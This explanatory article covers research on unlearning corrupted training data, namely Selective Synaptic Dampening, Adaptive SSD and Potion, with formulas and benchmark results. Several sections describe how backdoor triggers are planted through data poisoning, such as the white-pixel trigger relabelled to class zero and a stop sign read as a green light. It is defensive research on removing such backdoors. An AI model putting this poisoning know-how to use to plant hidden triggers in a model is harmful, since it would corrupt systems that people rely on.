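# Stefan Schoepf's work on unlearning poisoned and erroneous training data: adaptive SSD and Potion

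## Selective Synaptic Dampening and the problem of corrupted training data, 2023 to early 2024

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen training samples had never been used. Deleting the samples and retraining from scratch would achieve this, but the field exists largely because retraining is slow and expensive. Privacy law drove most of the early work, because the EU's GDPR and similar rules let people ask a company to erase their data, and a model may have memorised some of it. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, lists AI safety and model quality alongside regulatory compliance as uses of unlearning. A developer may find out after training that some of the data was wrong, or that somebody had tampered with it.

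Stefan Schoepf (also spelled Schöpf) and Jack Foster began working on unlearning as doctoral students in the Supply Chain AI Lab at the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing. Alexandra Brintrup, a professor of digital manufacturing, heads the lab. In 2023 the three published an unlearning method called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD). In 2024 they built on it with two methods for repairing models trained on bad data. Adaptive SSD deals with mislabelled records, and Potion deals with planted backdoors.

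In unlearning, the forget set holds the samples that the developer tells the method to remove, and the retain set holds the rest of the training data. The retain set therefore includes any bad samples the developer has overlooked.

### How SSD works

Large neural networks tend to memorise individual training examples, and some of their parameters (the weights adjusted in training) become highly specialised. Foster, Schöpf and Brintrup (2023) use this in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*. A parameter that matters a great deal for the forget set and very little for the training data as a whole probably stores something specific to the forget set, so shrinking it should remove that information and leave nearly everything else intact. In their example, a model given a photograph of Jane Smith's face should still recognise that it shows a person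 but no longer recognise her.

SSD first measures how much each parameter matters for a set of data, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For each training sample in the set, the model gives some probability to the sample's recorded label. SSD calculates how fast the logarithm of that probability changes as a single parameter changes, squares the rate so that rises and falls count alike, and averages the squares over all the samples. The result is one non-negative number per parameter, its importance for that set. The full matrix would also have an entry for every pair of parameters. For ResNet18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, that would be over 100 trillion entries, so SSD keeps only the diagonal.

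This average is used because, near the end of training, it approximates how sharply the model's error rises when the parameter changes, and computing it takes only first derivatives, which training software already produces. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), which compares ways to calculate the quantity, calls the version that uses recorded labels the "empirical" Fisher and notes that optimisation researchers have warned against treating it as the true Fisher. SSD depends less on its accuracy than an optimiser would, because SSD only compares one importance with another.

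The comparison works as follows. For each parameter, let $I_f$ be its importance for the forget set and $I_D$ its importance for the full training data. SSD selects the parameter if

$$I_f > \alpha I_D$$

where alpha is a threshold that the user sets. With alpha at 10, a parameter must matter more than ten times as much for the forget set as for the data overall. SSD leaves all other parameters alone and multiplies each selected one by

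$$\beta = \min\left(\frac{\lambda I_D}{I_f},\ 1\right)$$

where lambda is a second setting, for the strength of the shrinking. The cap of 1 prevents a large lambda from making weights grow.

Suppose a weight has the value 0.6, with importance 6 for the forget set and 0.5 for the full data, and suppose alpha is 10 and lambda is 1. The ratio of the importances is 12, which is above 10, so SSD selects the weight. Beta is 0.5 divided by 6, or about 0.083, and the weight drops from 0.6 to 0.05. Had its forget-set importance been 4, the ratio would have been 8 and the weight would have stayed at 0.6. (The equation in the 2023 paper also has the weight itself inside the minimum, which would multiply it in twice and give 0.03. The accompanying text describes beta as a dampening factor with an upper bound of 1, so the form above is evidently what the three meant.)

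Foster and colleagues chose dampening over pruning, which sets weights to zero, because pruning treats a parameter barely over the threshold like one far beyond it. Dampening shrinks selected weights more as their ratio rises, so a ratio of 20 leaves a twentieth of the weight and a ratio of 100 leaves a hundredth. The change at the threshold is still abrupt, since a weight with a ratio of 9.9 keeps its full value and one with a ratio of 10.1 loses about nine tenths of it. In general, beta stays below lambda divided by alpha, so the cap of 1 applies only if lambda is larger than alpha.

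SSD compares importances on the forget set with those on the full training data, although strictly it should use the retain set for the comparison. Doing so would require another pass over almost all the training data for every new removal request. SSD instead computes the full-data importances once and stores them, after which the developer can discard the training data. This approximation does little harm as long as the forget set is a tiny part of the training data.

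### What SSD did well, and its two settings

The first tests covered privacy-style forgetting in image classifiers. In one, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had to forget the class "rocket". SSD changed 1.7% of the parameters. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 76.3% to 74.5%. A model retrained without rockets scored 72.8% on the other classes. The run, including loading the model and measuring the results, took about 120 seconds with SSD and 1,805 with retraining.

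With the same settings, forgetting another class, "baby", reduced accuracy on the remaining 99 classes from 76.4% to 44.1%. Raising alpha from 10 to 20 brought it back to 73.0%, and the model still fully forgot "baby". Foster and colleagues had found their usual values, alpha 10 and lambda 1, with 50 runs of an automated search on only two classes. They used alpha 50 and lambda 0.1 for a face-recognition task, and alpha 5 or 25, depending on the task, for a Vision Transformer, a larger network of a different design. They considered this variation tolerable because the values stayed within about one order of magnitude, but they listed it as a practical limitation and proposed automatic selection as future work. They attempted this with Adaptive SSD in February 2024.

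These tests treated the retrained model as the ideal, and forgetting too thoroughly counted as a fault. A classifier that labels a Boeing a mushroom while still recognising other aircraft reveals that something has been removed. The three researchers therefore ran membership inference attacks, which use a model's outputs to predict whether a sample was in its training data. The attack identified 93.4% of the rocket images as training data before unlearning and 2.2% after SSD, close to the 1.0% for the retrained model.

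That is a sensible target when somebody wants their photographs deleted. With corrupted data it can be the wrong one.

### Corrective unlearning

In February 2024, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) gave the bad-data case its own name, corrective unlearning, in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They defined it as undoing the harm that manipulated or wrong training data has done to a model, when the developer may know only part of that data. They assumed an adversary who can alter inputs, labels or both in any portion of the training set. The developer learns of the manipulation after training, through internal monitoring or a tip-off, and can identify some of the bad samples, but does not know in advance what kind of manipulation it was. In a problem with many classes, the developer does not know the correct labels either.

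The term "discovery rate", from Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, means the share of the bad data that the developer has found. Goel and colleagues wrote this share as a ratio of set sizes and assumed that the samples found are representative of the samples missed. The assumption matters because a method can only generalise from 50 known bad samples to 450 unknown ones if the two groups have something in common.

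They asked four things of a corrective method:

- It should raise accuracy on the affected domain, measured against the correct labels. For a planted trigger, the affected domain is every image that contains the trigger, including images the model has never seen.
- It should leave accuracy on everything else intact. The loss here, in percentage points, is the model damage.
- It should work when the discovery rate is below 100%.
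- It should be fast.

Privacy is not on the list. A cat labelled "dog" is not confidential, so the developer needs no formal guarantee or membership inference test. Removing bad data should also improve the model on the inputs that the data spoiled, whereas removing good data usually makes a model slightly worse. Some privacy methods deliberately scramble the model's answers on the forget set, which makes no sense here because the developer wants the right answers on those samples. Restoring the correct label is called healing, and it is a harder test than stopping the wrong one.

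The largest difference is that retraining is the gold standard only when the developer has found all the bad data. In a training set of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned ones, the developer might find only 400. Retraining without those 400 is exact unlearning in the traditional sense, but the new model still trains on 100 poisoned images. If those are enough to implant the backdoor, the new model will have it, and any faster method that perfectly imitates retraining will reproduce it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) restates the problem in the same terms, explaining that it gets harder as the identified fraction falls because the retain set includes all the bad data the developer hasn't found.

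Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) later relaxed the assumptions further in *Subtract the Corruption*, where the developer no longer has any of the training data and works from a small substitute set of samples with the suspected type of corruption.

### Testing unlearning methods on partly discovered corruption

Goel and colleagues tested existing methods by deliberately corrupting two standard datasets, CIFAR100 and the ten-class CIFAR10. They used a ResNet-9 network for CIFAR10 and a much wider network, WideResNet-28x10, for CIFAR100. For each corruption, they raised the discovery rate from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

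One corruption was BadNet, a classic poisoning attack. They turned 0.3% of the pixels (about three in a CIFAR image) white near the bottom right corner of some training images and changed the labels of those images to class zero. A network trained on this data tends to classify any image with the white pixels, known as a poison trigger, as class zero. They poisoned 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the training set, or 100 to 1,000 images.

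The other corruption left the images unchanged but swapped labels between two classes, cats and dogs in CIFAR10 and maples and oaks in CIFAR100. This could happen without an attacker, for instance when annotators misread their guidelines. The largest version on CIFAR10 affected 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images per class, so half of the cats were labelled "dog" and half of the dogs were labelled "cat".

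They compared five methods: retraining from scratch without the forget set; fine-tuning on the retain set, in the hope that the network will forget the rest; SCRUB, which alternates between raising the error on the forget set and preserving performance elsewhere; Bad Teacher, which pushes answers on the forget set towards those of an untrained network; and SSD.

Goel and colleagues tuned SSD generously, trying 50 combinations of ten alpha values and five lambda values. Choosing among them is awkward for a developer who does not know the correct labels. They scored each resulting model by giving equal weight to its accuracy on validation data and the share of the forget set on which its answer no longer matched the recorded label. A developer can compute both without knowing what the manipulation was.

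With 1% of the training data poisoned with the trigger, retraining failed badly even when the developer had found 80% of the poisoned images. When the developer had found all of them, retraining reached the highest accuracy of any method. Fine-tuning and SCRUB, which also learn from the retain set, failed in much the same way. Bad Teacher did poorly at every discovery rate because it trains the model to give random answers on the forget set rather than correct ones.

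SSD removed the trigger's effect at 10% discovery, with 50 of the 500 poisoned images known. The repaired model also gave the correct labels for test images with the trigger and for the poisoned training images. SSD was the fastest method, averaging 1.8 minutes compared with 50 for retraining. However, it significantly reduced accuracy on clean images across the discovery rates on both datasets, while the other methods preserved it.

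Some of this damage may come from the choice of settings. When Goel and colleagues plotted every combination of settings for CIFAR10 at 50% discovery, poison removal and clean accuracy tended to rise together, but only a few of the models with the highest clean accuracy had stopped responding to the trigger. Good settings were therefore rare, and a developer without a reliable way to find them could easily end up with a damaged model or a working backdoor.

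On swapped labels, SSD did no better than the untreated model at any discovery rate, and on CIFAR10 none of the combinations Goel and colleagues tried beat that model on the confused classes. Retraining, fine-tuning and SCRUB improved gradually as the discovery rate rose, though they too needed most of the bad data to be identified. Small swaps were easy to miss. In the smallest version, accuracy on new cats and dogs barely fell, yet the models still repeated the wrong labels on the mislabelled training images. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend checking both new images and the mislabelled training images.

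They explain the split by where a network stores each kind of corruption. A trigger is one small feature that the network associates with class zero wherever it appears. The network can store that association in a few parameters that do almost nothing for ordinary images, which is why pruning a small set of weights was already a well-known defence against backdoors. Swapped labels have no such feature. They distort what the network learns about cats and dogs in general, and the parameters involved also help it recognise clean images of both. Goel and colleagues hypothesised that a label swap may affect the weights more uniformly, which would leave few parameters that stand out enough for SSD to find.

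The two corruptions also differed in size, which complicates the comparison. The main poisoning test manipulated 1% of the data, while the CIFAR10 label swap changed 10%. Because the full training data contains the forget set, a larger forget set also raises the full-data importance, the denominator of the ratio. SSD's failure on the CIFAR10 swap could therefore be partly due to the number of corrupted samples. That number cannot fully explain the failure, because SSD also failed on the CIFAR100 swap, where both corruptions covered 1% of the data.

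## Adaptive SSD for data entry errors, February 2024

A company that predicts late deliveries may train its model on records that staff typed into Excel sheets, and some of the labels will be wrong. In *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) studied the case where the company has found all the wrong records but does not know their correct labels. Existing model-editing methods would need those labels to correct the network, so the company can only retrain without the records or try to unlearn them.

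The three submitted the paper on 6 February 2024, the same month in which Goel and colleagues defined corrective unlearning. The paper does not use that term, but in their terms its discovery rate is 100%, the only case in which Goel and colleagues still accept retraining without the bad data as the best possible outcome.

Adaptive SSD (ASSD) also addresses the practical weakness of the 2023 method, which is that its two settings need tuning. Tuning them properly can take as much computation as the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. For example, *UnAct* (2026), which compares SSD with a newer method, chose the alpha for each size of forget set that brought SSD closest to a retrained model. This required a retrained model at every size, which a company could simply use instead of SSD.

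### The case against random labels

Some unlearning methods give the forget set random labels and train the network on them for a few more epochs (passes through the data). Schoepf and colleagues argue that this is unsuitable for correcting errors because the new labels are wrong too. For example, a cat might be labelled a ship.

Foster and colleagues published supporting results in 2023. In one test, they tried to remove the influence of 100 randomly chosen CIFAR10 training images from a ResNet18. A model retrained without those images still classified 94.1% of them correctly, because the remaining training data contained many similar images. After SSD, the network classified 93.6% correctly. After amnesiac unlearning, which assigns random incorrect labels to the images and retrains on them, it classified only 59.0% correctly. Amnesiac unlearning had made the network misclassify images that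 it could have classified correctly from what it learned from other images.

Schoepf and colleagues cite *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) for the cat and ship example, but the citation is a poor fit because the objection holds against Amnesiac and not against the method in that paper. The method takes a small sample of images from the unwanted class and the other classes, finds the patterns of activity in each layer that are peculiar to the unwanted class, and edits the weights once to suppress them. It assigns no labels and runs no extra epochs. In a four-class illustration, the deleted class's region went to its nearest neighbours, so the model would be more likely to classify a forgotten cat as a dog than as a ship.

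### Setting alpha from the size of the forget set

In 2023 the group had guessed that a developer could estimate SSD's settings from the model's losses on the forget set. ASSD sets them from a simpler measure, the size of the forget set relative to the training data. This rule depends on three assumptions.

The first is that lambda, the strength of the shrinking, can stay at 1, as in all the earlier tests except face recognition. Only alpha then has to be chosen.

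The second assumption is that real data has a long tail of rare cases, which a large network has to memorise in a few specialised parameters. The third is that similar samples share parameters. If the forget set doubles, many of the added samples will depend on parameters that the original samples already used, so the number of parameters to shrink should less than double, which is consistent with logarithmic growth.

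ASSD first computes a percentile $p$:

$$p = 100 - \log\left(1 + 100 \times \frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right)$$

Here $|D_f|$ is the number of samples in the forget set and $|D|$ the number in the full training data. ASSD then calculates the importance ratio $I_f / I_D$ for every parameter and sets alpha at the $p$-th percentile of those ratios. The remaining steps are the same as in SSD. The forget-set importance has to be the numerator, as in SSD's selection rule, or the percentile would not pick out the parameters most specialised towards the forget set.

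Because $p$ per cent of the ratios lie below the $p$-th percentile, the logarithm is the percentage of parameters that ASSD selects. With natural logarithms, a forget set of 1% gives log 2, or about 0.69% of the parameters, which is roughly 76,000 of the 11 million in a ResNet18. A forget set of 10% gives log 11, or about 2.4%, so ASSD selects about three and a half times as many parameters for ten times as many samples. (With base-10 logarithms the shares would be 0.30% and 1.04%.) SSD changed 1.7% of the ResNet18's parameters to forget the class "rocket", which is 1% of CIFAR100, so if the logarithm is natural, ASSD would change far fewer parameters in that case.

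A relative threshold also avoids a problem that a fixed alpha has with large forget sets. The full training data includes the forget set. If importance is an average taken sample by sample, and the forget set makes up a share $s$ of the data, then

$$I_D \ge s\,I_f, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{I_f}{I_D} \le \frac{1}{s}$$

With a forget set of 10%, no ratio can exceed 10, so SSD at its usual alpha of 10 would select nothing. ASSD lowers alpha until it selects its quota of weights. Because of the same bound, no weight can shrink below a tenth of its original value when lambda is 1.

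The quota does not depend on what the records in the forget set contain. ASSD selects the same number of parameters for five hundred records with the same mistake as for five hundred with unrelated mistakes, although by the third assumption the unrelated ones should occupy more parameters. Random typing errors are mostly unrelated, and dampening later failed on random label errors in image classifiers.

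### Comparison with SSD on images

Schoepf and colleagues first repeated the privacy-style tests from the SSD paper, with the same networks and classes. ASSD reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero in every test that removed a whole class, and it avoided SSD's worst results. When the ResNet18 forgot the CIFAR100 class "baby", its accuracy on the remaining classes was 76.10% with ASSD, compared with 44.05% with SSD at its standard settings and 72.98% with SSD using a hand-picked alpha.

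On the Vision Transformer, SSD instead removed too little. Accuracy was still 36.89% on "lamp" and 53.53% on a broader class of household electrical devices, both of which SSD was supposed to remove. ASSD reduced both to zero, and its accuracy on the other classes was less than half a percentage point lower than SSD's.

Schoepf and colleagues report that this reliability comes with slightly lower accuracy on the retain set, which they expected because they had chosen SSD's settings for these benchmarks. Accuracy was lower for the Vision Transformer on CIFAR100, but on the ResNet18, ASSD kept more accuracy than SSD for all five CIFAR100 classes. ASSD's largest loss against SSD on the ResNet18 was for a class of natural scenes in CIFAR20, which groups CIFAR100's classes into 20 broader ones. Accuracy on the other classes was 79.32% with ASSD and 82.33% with SSD.

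The tests on subclasses went less well. The network learns the 20 broad classes and must then forget one subclass, such as pictures of the sea within natural scenes. A ResNet18 retrained without any sea pictures still put 91.47% of them in the right broad class, because they resemble the other natural scenes. After unlearning, the figure was 75.35% with SSD and 34.20% with ASSD.

Schoepf and colleagues call this "stronger unlearning", but it is worse by the standard they set in 2023, which was to match the retrained model. In the SSD paper, they had used this same subclass to warn about methods that forget too much. Their example was Amnesiac, which left 46.78% accuracy on the sea pictures. The membership inference attack identified only 4.45% of those pictures as training data, compared with 52.09% for the retrained model. ASSD's figures were even lower than Amnesiac's, at 34.20% for accuracy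 and 2.60% for the attack.

On the Vision Transformer, accuracy on the sea pictures was 84.81% after ASSD and 97.05% after SSD, compared with 95.12% for the retrained model. SSD was again closer to the retrained model, and it was also closer on the attack. Both methods differed more from retraining on babies, which belong to the broad class "people". The retrained ResNet18 recognised 80.03% of the babies as people, compared with 8.85% after SSD and none after ASSD.

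This matters for error correction as well as for privacy. The sea pictures had correct labels and the retrained network could still classify most of them, so the lost accuracy is damage. A mislabelled delivery record may also resemble many correct ones, and the company wants the model to keep what it learned from those.

The remaining image test removed 100 random CIFAR10 images, which is closest to scattered data entry errors, except that the labels were correct. After ASSD, the ResNet18 classified 95.30% of the forgotten images correctly, the same as before, and its accuracy on the other images fell from 90.71% to 90.67%. The retrained model's figures were also close to the original's, so ASSD passed the test, but so would a method that did nothing.

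### Predicting late deliveries

Schoepf and colleagues tested error correction on a public e-commerce dataset, training networks to predict delivery delays. The networks were small by current standards, with two layers of 50 neurons, three layers of 100, or five layers of 250. The researchers mislabelled randomly chosen training records at six rates from 0.25% to 10%, with 100 random error scenarios for each rate. The forget set contained the mislabelled records.

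They compared ASSD with the untreated network (the baseline), with full retraining on the remaining data, and with one epoch of fine-tuning on that data at a very low learning rate. These are the mean accuracies on test data before and after ASSD, in per cent:

| Wrong labels | 5×250 baseline | 5×250 ASSD | 3×100 baseline | 3×100 ASSD | 2×50 baseline | 2×50 ASSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 85.95 | 85.98 | 86.34 | 86.35 | 86.72 | 86.76 |
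| 1% | 86.00 | 86.61 | 86.38 | 86.96 | 86.76 | 86.88 |
| 2.5% | 86.18 | 87.10 | 86.54 | 87.10 | 86.92 | 87.05 |
| 5% | 86.39 | 86.86 | 86.70 | 87.42 | 87.07 | 87.47 |
| 7.5% | 86.51 | 85.36 | 86.84 | 87.14 | 87.16 | 87.10 |
| 10% | 86.56 | 82.53 | 86.92 | 87.04 | 87.25 | 87.13 |

At error rates up to 5%, ASSD beat both the baseline and fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons. The gains over the baseline were small. The largest was 0.92 percentage points of accuracy, for the biggest network at 2.5% errors. At 0.25% errors the gain was at most 0.04 points, and for the middle network it was not statistically significant. ASSD's lead over fine-tuning ranged from 0.03 to 0.99 points. On the training data, however, fine-tuning did better than ASSD for the two smaller networks at 1% errors.

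One gentle epoch of fine-tuning is also a weak baseline. SCRUB, one of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested, would have been a stronger one, but Schoepf and colleagues did not include it in the delivery test. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), which introduced SCRUB, had already tested it on label errors, with a forget set of exactly the mislabelled examples. Those errors were swaps between two image classes, and SCRUB removed the confusion more consistently than the methods it was compared with.

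At a 1% error rate, ASSD helped the larger networks more, with gains of 0.61, 0.58 and 0.12 points from the largest network to the smallest. ASSD targets memorised errors, and Schoepf and colleagues suggest that a larger network has more room to memorise wrong records, while a small one has to generalise.

ASSD also damaged the largest network most. At 7.5% errors, the network's accuracy fell below the baseline, and at 10% it fell by four points, to 82.53%, with wide variation between scenarios. Schoepf and colleagues attribute this to the amount of change needed, since ASSD includes no extra training to repair the network after the edit. They add that so many errors probably indicate a systematic fault in the company's data collection, which it should fix at the source. However, the middle network still gained slightly at 10%. ASSD shrinks the same percentage of parameters in all three networks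 because it sets that percentage using only the forget set's share of the data, and the percentage was evidently too high for the largest network.

### What the gains measure

In the baseline results, the untreated networks did better on the test data as the researchers corrupted more labels. From 0.25% to 10% errors, accuracy rose at every step, for a total gain of 0.61 points for the largest network, 0.58 for the middle one and 0.53 for the smallest. This is odd because the paper starts from the premise that such errors reduce a model's performance.

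At the lowest error rate, the networks were retrained on 99.75% of the data, with no planted errors. They scored 86.19%, 86.62% and 86.96%, from largest to smallest. Even more oddly, all three scored higher when trained with 10% of the labels wrong.

The results look more normal when compared at the same error rate. At error rates up to 2.5%, retraining without the wrong records beat the baseline for every network, as expected if the errors did harm. But at 2.5% and 5%, ASSD beat retraining for every network, even though retraining is supposed to be the upper limit on performance.

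Schoepf and colleagues suggest a two-part explanation. Retraining loses a noticeable part of the training data, which may hurt more than learning the errors and then unlearning them. The wrong labels may also make a network more robust, so it ends up better once fine-tuning or unlearning removes their direct effect. The rising baselines fit the second part, but support for the first is mixed. The middle network's retrained accuracy fell from 87.24% with 1% of the data removed to 86.40% with 7.5% removed, but the largest network's was higher with 10% removed than with 0.25%.

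The largest network's retrained accuracy rose from 86.19% to 86.77% when the share of removed data rose from 0.25% to 1%. Neither training set contained planted errors and the two were almost the same size, so something other than the wrong labels can evidently move these networks' accuracy by half a percentage point. The difference is as large as most of ASSD's gains, which raises further doubt about what caused them.

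If wrong labels do not lower accuracy in this task, unlearning cannot have raised it simply by undoing their damage. ASSD shrinks unusually specialised weights, which might help an overfitted network whichever records are in the forget set. Running ASSD with an equally large forget set of randomly chosen correct records would test this. An equal rise in accuracy would mean that the benefit comes from the shrinking itself, while a smaller rise or none would be much stronger evidence that ASSD had removed the errors. The published results include neither this control nor a network trained on the complete data with every label intact.

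## Potion for partly discovered poison, June to September 2024

ASSD assumes that the company has found every wrong record. A developer can rarely assume this when an attacker has tampered with the training data, because the attacker tries to hide the poisoned samples. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024), which followed ASSD by four months, addresses this case. Its example is a vision system for self-driving cars that reads a stop sign as a green light whenever the sign has a small pattern in one corner. Other researchers had already shown that an attacker could poison datasets collected from the web, and no detector is likely to catch every poisoned sample.

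The three used the white-pixel trigger from the benchmark by Goel and colleagues, with the same two networks and amounts of poison. They added a harder case, one-shot healing, in which the developer has found only one poisoned image. SSD, the leading existing method, reduced clean accuracy on this benchmark by 5.68 percentage points on average, with unpredictable drops of up to 20 points even after extensive tuning. Schoepf and colleagues considered it too unreliable to use in practice.

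Potion shrinks weights the same way SSD does, but it ranks them with a new importance estimate, XLF, and uses a search called Poison Trigger Neutralisation (PTN) to determine how many of the highest-ranked weights to shrink.

### Why ASSD's rule breaks down

ASSD decides how many parameters to shrink from the size of the forget set. If an attacker has poisoned 500 of 50,000 training images and the developer has found 50, the forget set is 0.1% of the data, and ASSD would select about 0.095% of the parameters (with natural logarithms). If the developer had found all 500, ASSD would select 0.69%, about seven times as many. But the network and its backdoor are the same in both cases. The number of images found depends on how good the detector is, and is a poor guide to how many weights store the trigger.

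The 450 undiscovered images also contaminate the retain set, but they do little harm to the importances. A weight that matters only for images with the trigger can still have an importance ratio of about 100 when 1% of the data is poisoned, and about 50 when 2% is, both far above SSD's usual threshold of 10. SSD also never trains on the retain set, so the network cannot relearn the trigger from the undiscovered images.

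Contamination of the remaining data is more harmful at the stage where the developer checks the result. A drop in accuracy on this data normally indicates damage, but if some of it is poisoned, accuracy also drops when the network stops repeating the attacker's labels, which is what the developer wants. In the example, this could account for up to 0.9 points. That is small compared with the average drop SSD causes, but not compared with the 1.41-point drop that Potion later achieved. Schoepf and colleagues therefore argue that an ordinary search for settings optimizes an ill-defined objective.

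### XLF: a less extreme measure of importance

XLF starts from loss-free SSD, which the group had published earlier in 2024. The original SSD measures how strongly each parameter affects the probability of the recorded label. Loss-free SSD needs no labels because it uses a measure that Aljundi and colleagues devised in 2018 for continual learning, where a network must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Under this measure, a parameter is important if changing it slightly would change the network's output a lot.

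For an image $x$, the output $f(x)$ is a list of numbers, one per class. Its length, $\lVert f(x)\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Loss-free SSD calculates how fast the squared length changes with each parameter $\theta_i$, ignores the sign, and averages over the $N$ images in the set:

$$\Omega_i^{\text{LF}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x_k)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

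Using the length saves time, because the software then has to differentiate one number per image instead of one for each class. XLF uses the length itself and drops the square:

$$\Omega_i^{\text{XLF}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x_k)\rVert}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The chain rule shows what difference this makes:

$$\frac{\partial \lVert f(x)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i} = 2\,\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\frac{\partial \lVert f(x)\rVert}{\partial \theta_i}$$

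The 2 cancels when SSD divides one importance by another, but the length remains, so loss-free SSD weights each image by the length of its output. If a parameter affects the output length of two images equally, and the outputs have lengths 5 and 20, loss-free SSD counts the second image four times as much as the first, while XLF counts them equally. If all outputs had the same length, the two measures would select the same parameters.

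A few images with large outputs can distort an average over 50 found samples much more easily than one over 50,000. This matters because SSD uses ratios. Aljundi and colleagues had warned that their measure is less reliable for inputs from sparsely sampled regions, where it can make a parameter look far less important than it is. In continual learning, such an underestimate slightly lowers accuracy on some old data, but in SSD it can end up in the denominator and inflate the ratio.

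Suppose a weight has an importance of 0.002 for the forget set and a true importance of 0.001 for the full data. The ratio is 2, so SSD with an alpha of 10 should leave the weight alone. If SSD instead estimates the full-data importance at 0.0001, the ratio becomes 20. SSD then selects the weight and, with lambda at 1, shrinks it to a twentieth of its value, although ordinary images need it. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that such mistakes cause most of SSD's damage.

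They decided against looking for a more accurate importance estimate because such estimates take much more computation and often bring no better results. One earlier method took far longer than full retraining and still did worse than SSD. XLF still uses rough estimates but is meant to make the extreme ones rarer.

In a toy example with random outputs, the squared version produced more extreme importances. Schoepf and colleagues add that dropping the square loses no information, since squaring a number adds none. This is true for a single image, but when the method averages over many images, the square changes how much each one counts and can change the ranking of the parameters. XLF depends on that change, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

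### PTN: searching for the number of weights to change

PTN replaces ASSD's fixed quota with a search for the share of parameters to shrink. It uses the discovered poisoned images as a stand-in for the undiscovered ones. Before unlearning, the network gives nearly all of the discovered images the attacker's label. PTN shrinks a small share of the parameters, those with the highest importance ratios, and measures how often the network still gives that label. It then tries larger shares until this rate falls below 20% of its starting value.

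In the example with 50 found images, suppose the network first assigns all 50 to class zero, the attacker's choice. The search stops when fewer than ten remain there. The counts might go from 50 to 47, then 29, then 8, at which point PTN keeps the model. This requires no information about the other 450 poisoned images. If they carry the same trigger, the weights that PTN shrank to repair the 50 should be the same ones that caused the network to misclassify the 450.

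Stopping at 20% can leave up to nine of the 50 images with the attacker's label, but a repaired network should still give some images that label. If the attacker put the trigger on images at random, about five of the 50 in a ten-class dataset belong to class zero anyway, and the network should keep them there. It will also put a few others there by mistake. To reach 0%, PTN would have to keep shrinking weights after the trigger had stopped working, and the last few images would change class only because the network was getting worse at recognising everything. Schoepf and colleagues call the margin a buffer against over-forgetting.

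The stopping rule checks only that the network no longer assigns an image to class zero. It does not check whether the new label is correct, because the developer may not know the correct label. A ruined network that labels every image a truck would also pass. PTN guards against this by stopping at the first setting that passes, which should be the least damaging one if the search starts from a cautious setting.

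The paper is inconsistent about where the search starts. It bases the starting share of weights on the size of the forget set, as in ASSD. The printed formula then multiplies that share by 25, while the text suggests dividing it by 25. For the 50 found images, ASSD's share is 0.095%. Dividing gives about 0.004%, or some 420 weights in a network with 11 million. Multiplying gives 2.4%, or about 262,000 weights, which is more than three times what ASSD would select if the developer had found all 500 images. A search that began there could pass the test at once and do a lot of unnecessary damage, so division is much more plausible. Schoepf has published the code on GitHub under the name if-loops, and it is a safer source for PTN's starting value than the formula.

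The search takes little compute because PTN can reuse the same importances at every step. Each step involves only shrinking some weights and running the network on the found poison. The steps are independent, so a developer can run several at once.

Accuracy measured on the found images is less reliable when there are few of them. If the network still gave the attacker's label to 20% of all poisoned images, an estimate from a random sample of 50 would typically be off by five or six percentage points. With a sample of ten, the number a developer has after finding a tenth of the poison at the lowest poisoning rate, it would be off by about 13. With one image, accuracy is either 100% or zero, so the 20% margin has no effect.

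### Results on the white-pixel trigger

Schoepf and colleagues varied the discovery rate from a single image to all of the poison, and judged healing by the true labels of test images that carry the trigger. Potion healed 93.72% of the poison on average, compared with 83.41% for SSD and 40.68% for retraining without the found images. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.41 points on average, a quarter of SSD's 5.68. (The healing figures are evidently relative to what a clean network could achieve. Retraining reaches 99.99% in one comparison, and no network of this kind classifies CIFAR100 that well.)

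These averages weight every discovery rate equally, which puts retraining at a large disadvantage. When the developer has found all of the poison, retraining reaches 99.99% healed, compared with 94.50% for Potion. Retraining is therefore the better choice for a developer who is sure that no poison is left and has time to retrain.

Potion's result with all the poison found is less than one point above its overall average, so finding more images hardly helps once the developer has a reasonable number. This makes sense if the found images all lead to the same small group of weights. The missing 5% or so may result from stopping early, since PTN allows some poison to remain by design.

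With a single known image, Potion healed 68.01%, even though the other 99 to 999 poisoned images were hidden in the training data. This is well below the average, probably because Potion cannot separate the trigger from the rest of the picture using only one image. If the attacker put the white pixels on a photograph of a ship, some of the weights that stand out will relate to the ship. Across 50 different photographs, the trigger is the main thing the images have in common.

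On CIFAR10, Potion took 11.29 seconds and retraining took 141.10 seconds, about 12 times as long. This saves only about two minutes on a network this small, but the same factor would matter far more for a model that takes weeks to train.

### Other triggers and a larger dataset

A trigger that is always the same white pixels in the same corner is close to the ideal case for Potion. The published version of the paper adds less favourable tests. Schoepf and colleagues tried other types of trigger on a Vision Transformer and used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

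The results were weaker in several of these tests. On ImageNet, Potion healed 70.83% of the poison with the pixel trigger, about 23 points below its average on the smaller datasets. With a sine-wave trigger, which lays a regular pattern of stripes over the image, Potion healed 68.00% and retraining healed 65.11%, so Potion's advantage shrank to about 3 points.

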